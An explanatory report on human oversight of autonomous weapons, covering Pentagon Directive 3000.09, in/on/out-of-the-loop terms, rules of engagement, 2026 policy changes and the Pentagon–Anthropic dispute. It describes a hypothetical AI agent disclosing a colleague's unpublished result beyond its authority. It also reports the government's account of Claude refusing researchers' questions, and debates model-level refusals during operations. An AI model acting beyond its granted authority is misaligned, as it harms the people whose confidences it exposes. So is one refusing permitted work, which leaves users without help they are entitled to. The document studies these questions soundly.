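# Human oversight of autonomous systems and the rules of delegated command

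## What it means to delegate authority to a machine

An organisation delegates authority to a machine when it lets an automated system act on its behalf, on a task and within limits that people have set. An air force does this when it lets a gun or a jammer select which incoming drone to stop. Hospitals, transport operators, trading firms and software companies do it less visibly. The vocabulary of delegation comes from the much older practice of one person acting for another, and it fits machines imperfectly.

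### The basic terms

Authority is the right to decide or act on behalf of an organisation. Delegating authority means granting that right for a stated task, within limits, while keeping the power to withdraw it. Responsibility is the duty to see that the work goes properly, and accountability is the obligation to explain a decision and bear the consequences. Control is the actual ability to bring about an outcome or prevent it, with or without the authority to do so.

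Oversight is harder to define, because people use the word for everything from design reviews to annual audits. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use it only for reducing risk while a system is running. They say a person can oversee a system by watching it and stepping in, or by setting the rules it runs under and inspecting the results afterwards.

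One of their examples shows how these notions differ. The head of a research group hands her correspondence to an AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without supervision. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose it tells a journalist about a colleague's unpublished result. She never gave it the right to disclose results, so it acted without authority, but it had control because the message went out before anyone read it. She had the duty to protect the group's confidences throughout. Her university may have to account for the leak to a funder, though nobody in its administration had a duty to check her email. If an assistant reads the agent's log every Friday, there was also oversight, but it could not have stopped this message.

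### The six parts of a complete delegation

A complete delegation specifies who grants the authority, for what task, within what limits, for how long, who can withdraw it, and who must be told afterwards what the system did. Older theories cover much of this. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who held that a manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the way, and assesses the work at the end. They also draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. Neither scheme, as they summarise it, includes an expiry date, although that is the easiest of the six parts to write down.

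An air base might buy a system to guard against small drones, in which radar and cameras find an object, software classifies it, and a jammer or gun stops it. Bases do need such systems. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, and the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, spent the autumn of 2026 trying to speed up approvals for defences against them.

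Delegating authority to a machine begins with knowing who may grant it. If nobody on the base knows who may switch the system to automatic fire, a technician may leave it on the factory setting, giving the machine a power that no one authorized. It is just as likely that the request will circulate among offices while drones fly overhead. Hegseth's memo of 28 September addressed this second failure. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval hurdle must now have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. The memo did not change the rules on operational use. Even with these requirements, the office designated to handle a review can change quickly. Vincent reports that a corrected copy dated 5 November routes completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for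 counter-drone work. An earlier version had named a deputy general counsel, so an officer using it would have sent the review to the wrong office.

The task needs to be more precise than "protect the base". Given only that instruction, a crew might jam a news photographer's drone well outside the fence, or use the system against a lost light aircraft. "Stop uncrewed aircraft that enter this airspace without permission" at least gives the crew criteria for checking a target.

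Limits set how far the system may go in doing the task. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. Without such a limit, the guard system could follow a drone past the fence and bring it down on a public road.

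The September memo tells approvers to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. An open-ended approval can outlast the circumstances that justified it. If the base allows automatic fire during a week of high alert without setting an end date, the permission could still stand a year later, after the officer who signed it has moved to another post and the software has gone through several updates.

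Withdrawing authority from a machine requires both a way to turn it off and permission to do so. Directive 3000.09 addresses the first by requiring clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. The base's own orders must grant the permission. Otherwise, a sergeant who sees the gun tracking an air ambulance may lose vital seconds telephoning for approval.

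Organisations seem most inclined to leave reporting vague. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages this. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest. Still, if no one collects the guard system's record, the system can make the same mistake every week, and no one will be able to explain why it fired any particular shot.

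A reporting rule can also bias the decisions it covers. Under the September memo, anyone who rejects a request to use counter-drone equipment must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. The November copy has officials record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither ExecutiveGov nor Vincent describes a matching duty for officials who approve a request. If approval requires no such explanation, an official who is unsure about a request has a reason to approve it, because denying it takes more work.

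### Why responsibility stays with the commander

Soldiers have a maxim that a commander may delegate authority but not responsibility. US Army doctrine likewise allows commanders to delegate authority, but they remain responsible to the commander above them and are always accountable for what happens, or fails to happen, in their command.

Under the maxim, delegating authority makes more people accountable without relieving the person who delegates it. When a general gives a colonel authority over a river crossing, the colonel answers to the general for how he uses it, and the general still answers to her own superior for what the colonel does. Because commanders remain accountable, the doctrine requires them to check on subordinates, even when their orders deliberately leave the method open.

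The Army teaches an American Civil War case that shows how a commander can check whether a subordinate has understood him. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant gave William T. Sherman the job of breaking up an opposing army and left him "free to execute it" in his own way, but asked for his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within a week with the plan and restated Grant's aim in his own words. Grant could judge from that letter whether Sherman had understood him.

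If a machine took Sherman's place, Grant alone would answer for the outcome, because a machine cannot bear consequences. Grant would also find it harder to check that his subordinate understood him. Baum and colleagues observe that human delegation relies on shared understanding, which a manager can test and correct in conversation. An AI agent has had no professional upbringing, and talking to it may not change how it is disposed to act. A current AI model could restate Grant's aim very well, but it is unclear how much Grant could learn from that about how the model would act in the field. Baum and colleagues propose writing down beforehand the purposes and commitments that a human colleague would have absorbed on the job, in a form the agent can follow and a person can later inspect.

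The Pentagon has already applied the maxim to AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI. They must treat the machine's code as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. That seems fair, because a developer can read code before releasing it. It is much less obviously fair to hold someone accountable when they had no chance to inspect or prevent what the machine did, and philosophers discuss such cases as a responsibility gap.

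### In, on and out of the loop

The most common way to describe a person's role is by their position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody in a position to approve or stop it. The guard system could run in any of these three ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the terms to the categories of Directive 3000.09.

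| Loop term | Pentagon category | The guard system in that mode |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a drone on the screen, and the gun then engages that drone |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The system picks and engages drones while an operator watches with a stop control |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | The system picks and engages drones, and nobody is in a position to halt it |

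The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition includes operator-supervised weapons, so a weapon that selects its own targets is still autonomous even if a person is ready to stop it. A weapon is semi-autonomous when an operator has selected the target.

The operator may select a single object or a specific group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class, such as a model of tank, does not. At the air base, an operator who marks "those six drones coming in from the north" is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she instead tells the system to engage any quadcopter inside the fence, she is using an autonomous one, even if she watches the screen closely.

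Even when a commander selects a particular group of targets, the group can break up before the weapons arrive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* presents a hypothetical in which a swarm of drones is launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose a formation that no longer exists, and the 2023 definitions do not settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one.

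"In the loop" can also suggest more human involvement than there is. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their target by themselves after launch. Some lock on only in flight, when the person's part is already over. These still count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to ensure, as far as possible, that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

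Policy can change a weapon's mode without any change to its hardware. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Accounts of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, also conflict. Its manufacturer says a human operator carries out strikes, while some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that forces there had used it without a data link to any operator. The manufacturer disputes this.

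Official usage is no more consistent. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which would ordinarily be called on-the-loop operation. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible only if the actions AI initiates don't involve "critical" decisions, or if the official was describing only present systems.

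### One system, several levels

Part of the confusion comes from giving a whole system one label. The habit goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation and gave engineers a ten-step scale. At the lowest step a person does everything by hand, at the next the computer offers a full set of options, and at the highest the machine is fully automatic. The scale became very influential, rather to Sheridan's surprise. Critics objected that it has a single dimension, so it shows every gain in automation as a loss of human control.

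Sheridan himself helped to fix this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions of a system to automate, and how far to automate each. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

The guard system's radar searches the sky and its software sorts drones from birds, both without human help. An operator then chooses whether to fire, and the gun aims and tracks automatically after that. Three of these four functions are highly automated, but the Pentagon's term for the system is semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target.

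That label is correct but leaves out a good deal. The operator's orders give her the right to decide, but the software has already made most of the decision, because she can choose only among the objects it has put on her screen. If it has classified a hostile drone as a bird, she never gets a decision to make. If it has marked a hobbyist's drone as hostile and she has four seconds, she will probably approve, relying on a classification she could not check.

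In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile. A wider definition would bring more of that earlier work under written rules, but it would not by itself give the operator more time or a better view of what the software has left out.

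Organisation theorists distinguish formal authority, the written right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The operator at the air base clearly has formal authority. Whether she also has real authority depends on what she can see, how much time she has and what happens when she says no, and her written grant of authority covers none of these. Pilots, doctors and programmers who work with automated systems may also have the written right to decide without actual control.

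## How armed forces set the limits of a weapon's authority

The operator at the air base is the last of several people who decide what her weapon may do. Officials in Washington decide whether the military may build and field it. A senior commander's rules of engagement set out when her unit may use force. An air-defence commander decides how sure a crew must be of a target that day, and her own officers choose how much of the firing sequence to leave to the computer. Anyone in this line can tighten the limits set above them but needs permission to loosen them.

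### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

In the United States, the limits start with Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense issued the first version in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Under its central rule, engineers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The rule does not require anyone to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt missile launchers in an empty valley for an hour. She knows what it will attack, where and for how long, and she can explain why that is acceptable. She has exercised judgment over the use of force before the drone finds anything, and on a natural reading of the rule that can be enough. The directive's text does not require a human operator in the loop, and much of it is a procedure for approving weapons that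 pick their own targets. Officials sometimes make it sound stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement of the department's position that 3000.09 means a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. There is a case for leaving it open, since a crew with three seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like a staff that plans a strike over a week. But a phrase this loose does little by itself to constrain an official who wants to approve a weapon. He can call the level of judgment appropriate, and nothing in the text proves him wrong.

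The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive limited only how long an engagement could last. The 2023 version added geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, so a weapon that finishes on time but outside its permitted area now breaks the rule as well. Designers must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which ones the system will perform. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Department also counts decoys, jamming and human error among the causes of failure, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame the crew for a wrong hit. Commanders must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the directive does not require them to avoid all risk by never firing.

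According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the British standard in Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024) is "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. "Oversight" suggests that a person keeps watching once the weapon is active, which the American wording doesn't strictly require. In practice the gap may be small, because both countries' rules leave "appropriate" open to interpretation and governments still disagree about what would make control meaningful.

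### Two approvals and four exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer, are among the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

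At the first review, when officials have only a design and plans, they check that the weapon will allow for human judgment, stay within its time and area limits, and account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they need evidence that the crew's training and controls worked in demonstrations, and that the engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour in the field. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail.

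Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If the algorithms, mission, targets or environment change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again. How often a weapon with monthly software changes needs new reviews therefore depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets "substantially".

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, because an operator picks their targets. Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as a jammer aimed at a drone, are also exempt. An autonomous weapon under an operator's supervision is exempt when it defends an inhabited base or a crewed ship or vehicle against a time-critical attack or a saturation attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive at once than a crew could deal with one by one. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised defence of deployed drones and robotic vessels, and did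 not limit it to urgent attacks.

Both defensive exemptions apply only to materiel targets, meaning equipment, not people. The 2012 version put this more bluntly, excluding "selecting humans as targets". Neither version bans weapons that select people as targets, but a developer who wants to build one has to persuade the three officials.

The air base's gun can gain or lose its exemption without any change to the hardware. While an operator watches it fire automatically at incoming drones, it needs no senior approval. If the base leaves it on automatic overnight with nobody at the screen, it is no longer supervised. The directive forbids combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as space, from using a weapon that way unless the three officials have approved it.

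The 2023 version drops a safeguard from the 2012 text, which required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that they would not pick new targets after losing contact with their operators. Under the 2023 version, a weapon intended to pick new targets in that situation would count as autonomous and go to senior review. The protection may therefore survive through that review, though the text does not say so explicitly.

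In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who would otherwise take part in it. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version drops that exception, although the armed services still have a separate duty to review the legality of the autonomous weapons they buy or modify. For counter-drone weapons, ExecutiveGov reports, Hegseth's September memo gives their lawyers ten days to complete the review once they have the necessary information.

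The directive does not cover unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or mines, even though a mine goes off with no further decision by anyone. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that chose and attacked enemy networks would not need the three officials' consent. Finally, it excludes any system that is not itself a weapon, which probably includes software that only recommends targets to a person. CSIS wants a wider definition to close that gap.

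### From rules of engagement to the console

Forces that have been given a weapon still need separate permission to fire it, which comes from rules of engagement. US joint doctrine defines these as directives from a competent military authority on when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. American standing rules leave unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. To use force for any other purpose, they need a superior's authority. A superior can declare an enemy force hostile, which allows units to attack it once they have identified it. She can also reserve decisions about certain weapons or targets for herself.

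These rules assume a reader who can judge a situation. If a jet flies toward a ship, descends and doesn't answer the radio, an officer might see hostile intent, or a pilot with a broken radio. A computer following fixed criteria compares the jet's height, speed, heading and transponder signal with thresholds, so somebody must first define "hostile intent" in numbers. Whoever picks the numbers decides, in effect, how the rule applies, and that may well be an engineer or a junior officer rather than the commander who signed the rules.

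Air defenders use a much shorter code, the weapons control status. An area air-defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares it for a particular area and time:

- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

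The weapons control status determines whether a crew may shoot down an aircraft that nobody can identify. Under "weapons tight", the crew must let it pass unless it attacks, because they may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may shoot down any aircraft not identified as friendly. A commander can switch between the two with one word on the radio. She can also set a stricter status for crewed aircraft than for drones, which makes sense if her own side's pilots are flying home through the area. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply under "weapons free".

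American cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. Its settings determine how much the crew leaves to the computer. The crew can work through an engagement by hand. They can stay "in the loop," with the computer tracking a target and preparing a shot that a person then fires. Or they can move "on the loop" and let the computer fire at anything that meets conditions the captain has approved beforehand. These conditions are if-then rules. For example, an object must be coming from a certain direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed. With the most automatic setting, the captain uses judgment to write those rules and decide when to switch them on, and may make no further decision before the ship fires.

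The US Navy commands its officers on a similar principle, which it calls command by negation. In a carrier group, the admiral puts one subordinate in charge of air defence, another in charge of hunting submarines, and so on. Each acts on their own initiative and reports what they are doing. The admiral listens to the reports and steps in only to forbid an action. Because silence counts as consent, subordinates can keep defending the fleet when a jammed radio would prevent them from getting permission.

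Supervising an automatic weapon resembles command by negation with a computer as the subordinate, but the Navy's decades of experience with human subordinates are limited evidence that such supervision is safe. An air-defence officer who sees something odd will usually report it, slow down or ask, whereas a computer reports only what its designers thought to include and slows down only if someone wrote a rule for that case. An admiral also has minutes or longer to say no, while a console operator may have only seconds. Even crews with the power to hold fire shot down an airliner from the cruiser Vincennes in 1988 and allied aircraft with Patriot batteries in 2003.

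### One weapon over open sea and over a city

In a hypothetical case, a destroyer is escorting cargo ships 300 miles from land, and intelligence officers expect an attack by low-flying missiles and drones. The air-defence commander declares weapons free for drones and missiles, and weapons tight for crewed aircraft. The captain then sets the ship's weapons to engage automatically, for four hours, anything that comes from the north, below 100 feet, faster than 400 knots and within 15 miles. No airliner flies that low and fast, and a missile that misses falls into the water. But if the crew hesitates, they may lose the ship and everyone aboard.

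A week later the destroyer is moored beside a city, with the same missiles and the same software. Airliners descend toward the airport, police helicopters fly low, and there is always a drone filming the harbour. Any missile that misses, and the debris from any that hits, will fall in the streets. The commander declares weapons tight for everything. The captain switches the automatic rule off, or limits it to a strip of water at the harbour mouth, and has an officer approve each shot.

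With the automatic setting off in port, an attack could get through that the setting would have stopped. Buildings hide low-flying objects until they are close, so the crew may have less time to respond than they had at sea. A captain can reasonably accept that risk to spare the people on shore, but another might not, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no help in deciding which of them is right.

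Officials in Washington would have no part in the change. In both places the weapon is a supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects, so it needs no senior approval. By contrast, if the Navy wanted to use a long-range drone over a city after the three officials had approved it for hunting ships at sea, the drone would have to go back to them, because the environment would differ substantially from the one they had reviewed. The exemption removes that check for the ship's weapon, so the people beside the harbour depend almost entirely on the local commander's orders.

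### The changes of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy meant to make the armed forces "AI-first". The public part of the strategy (Department of War, 2026, the administration's name for the Department of Defense) mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, and leaving a directive out of a memo does not repeal it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment, but the public text does not support this. The president's order in June to update 3000.09 also suggests that its central rule was still in force after January. However, the strategy has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a change there.

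The strategy's actual contents would have given Human Rights Watch better grounds for worry. The strategy sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board appears able to waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has. Hegseth also told the chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

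Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. Under 3000.09, testers must check that changes to a weapon have not damaged its critical safety features. If a commercial model is ever built into such a weapon, both demands will apply, leaving little time for testing. There are also few people to do the checking. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request cuts the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. KJZZ reports that the division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Four of the ten project officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office said their projects' requirements did not match the department's own responsible-AI principles.

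The targeting doctrine that the military approved in April raises the prospect of AI that initiates actions while people monitor. It goes further than the strategy in one passage, quoted by NDTV, which says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passage is a forecast in a new chapter on the future of targeting, and a commander could not cite it as permission to field such a system, but staffs do plan with these manuals. The planners also wrote that relying on AI calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they did not supply any. It is unclear whether they drew on the Iran war and its pace of strikes, and the public can't easily find out because the newest public edition dates from 2018.

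The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective. Under that definition, only people can belong to the chain, so an AI system may carry out an order but cannot be a link in the chain. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties when their people use AI.

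There was no public sign of the updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the directive without announcing it, as it did with the April doctrine. People outside the department still have only the 2023 version to go by.

In June, Liang reports, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law. This would matter because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. Under the draft, weapons would need a means of intervention and a fail-safe for manual control, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets and collect data on failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version was less detailed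 and left more to the Pentagon.

The last of the year's changes is a new command to prepare these weapons for use. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to name a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services is to set up its own component. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The milestones that Vincent lists concern career fields, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, and none of them changes who may approve an autonomous weapon or order it to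 fire. In June the Senate committee had proposed a similar command, which would have used its systems through the existing combatant commands.

A new unified command needs authority from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not grant it soon. The project's leaders wrote that, if legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". But a secretary can delegate only powers he already has, and those may not include some of the "service-like" ones he wants for the command.

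### Who may set limits, the supplier or the chain of command

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may add its own limits to the government's. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a leading AI model, Claude, on classified government networks. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

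The Pentagon did not accept the remaining two. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a restriction trained into a model takes effect in the middle of an operation, when a commander cannot lift it and people may die if the model refuses. As evidence that this could happen in practice, the department showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority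 Under FASCSA* (2026). There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president, who can remove a defense secretary, but neither voters nor the president can remove a company's directors. NSPM-11 later turned the concern into policy by prohibiting any supplier from having the ability to disable a system that American forces depend on, or to alter it without the government's approval.

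But refusal alone can't be what makes a system unreliable, because Directive 3000.09 itself requires weapons to stop or seek operator input when they cannot keep within their limits. The Pentagon objects to a stopping point chosen by someone outside the chain of command. Anthropic can reply that it stated its two limits openly, so any commander could plan around them. That reply works well for clear cases but not for doubtful ones, because the Pentagon's own officials disagree about where autonomy begins. Under a contract limit on "autonomous warfare", the company would be one of the parties interpreting the term, perhaps during an operation.

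Anthropic argued in court that Congress wrote the supply-chain law against hostile foreign actors, and that the government was punishing the company for its views on AI safety. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic's objection to the remedy seems right, whatever one thinks of the two limits, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and ordering every contractor to drop the supplier from its defence work goes much further.

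Hegseth's January strategy requires the department's contracts for AI services to include the phrase "any lawful use". That could cover uses that the department's own policy forbids, such as using an autonomous weapon that has skipped the senior review required by Directive 3000.09. Under such a contract, the only limits stricter than the law are the department's policies, which it can waive or rewrite. Limits set by suppliers therefore appeal to people who distrust the Pentagon. But a supplier's limit holds only while other suppliers insist on it too, and Human Rights Watch notes that OpenAI swiftly signed a deal that allowed any lawful use.

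Two courts have reached opposite results because Hegseth used two statutes. The first covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that statute, finding that openly enforcing a contract's terms does not fit that description. The second covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under that statute by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute, like the first, requires malice.

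Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban still stands. The majority held only that the secretary may exclude a supplier whose limits he finds dangerous, not that suppliers may not set limits. If Anthropic eventually wins, defence contractors could use its products in their work again, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from a company that sets no such limits.

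## What counts as meaningful human control

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may limit a weapon. Governments also disagree about how much a person must know and be able to do when a weapon uses force. They argue over three similar-sounding phrases for this requirement, and a weapon can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

### The three standards, word by word

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" describes a mental act, which a commander can finish before the weapon is launched. Control extends past launch, because someone who controls a weapon can still redirect or stop it. In its review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. The Pentagon instead deleted several references to control from the 2012 text. An official told civil society groups that the word had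 raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment. That is a weak reason to prefer "judgment", since the department has never defined the appropriate level of judgment either.

Governments and campaigners who want a treaty use the term "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states backed the concept in a joint statement in September 2025. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have proposed rules based on it. States would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody could use them without such control.

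British officials present "context-appropriate human involvement" as their way of achieving meaningful human control. Taken alone, "involvement" is a weaker term than "control" or "judgement", since an officer who only initials a form is still involved in the resulting action. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now combines the vocabularies in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command*.

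Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt missile launchers in an empty valley and cannot call it back. The American standard allows this if senior officials have approved the weapon. Meaningful human control probably does not, because nobody could stop the drone if herders walked into the valley. Under the British phrase, it depends on whether officials in London consider planning to be enough human involvement for an empty valley.

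| Standard | Held by | Would permit | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | A weapon that nobody can recall, within limits a commander has set | A weapon whose design leaves commanders no room to judge how it will use force |
| Meaningful human control | 42 states and many campaigners | A defensive gun that its crew understands and can switch off | A weapon that nobody can predict or stop |
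| Context-appropriate human involvement | Britain | Light supervision in some settings and close supervision in others | Very little by itself, except a weapon with no human role at all |

Supporters of meaningful human control have not agreed on a definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw on two earlier studies to find four elements that recur in the existing definitions. First, the operator needs training and clear, reliable information about the weapon and its surroundings. Second, she needs a way to intervene and enough time to understand what she sees. Third, engineers must have tested the weapon until it behaves predictably. Fourth, a framework of accountability must cover the weapon from design to disposal.

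### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that help explain why the listed elements amount to control, and what to conclude when a weapon has only some of them. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting. The tracing condition requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

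The crew at the air base would shoot at a drone because it threatens the base. If the drone turns out to be a lost hobbyist's, that reason disappears, and a gun that tracks reasons would not fire. A gun that shoots at anything of a certain size and speed tracks those features instead, and they match the crew's reasons only some of the time. Tracing can fail even when the paperwork is complete and several people have signed for the gun. The manufacturer's engineers may know how often the software mistakes birds for drones but nothing about the base, while the officers know the base but not the software. Then nobody understands what the gun is likely to do there.

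Under these two conditions, having a person at the switch is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, so a machine can run unattended for hours and still be under control. That seems right, and it is an advantage over the loop terms. The word "relevant" raises a difficulty, though. A weapon that faithfully carries out a commander's wish to kill civilians responds to somebody's reasons, so the account needs a separate view, from law or ethics, about whose reasons count.

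### The argument for requiring control

The case for making such control compulsory runs roughly like this:

1. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions.
2. These duties fall on people, and whether an attack meets them can change until the moment it happens.
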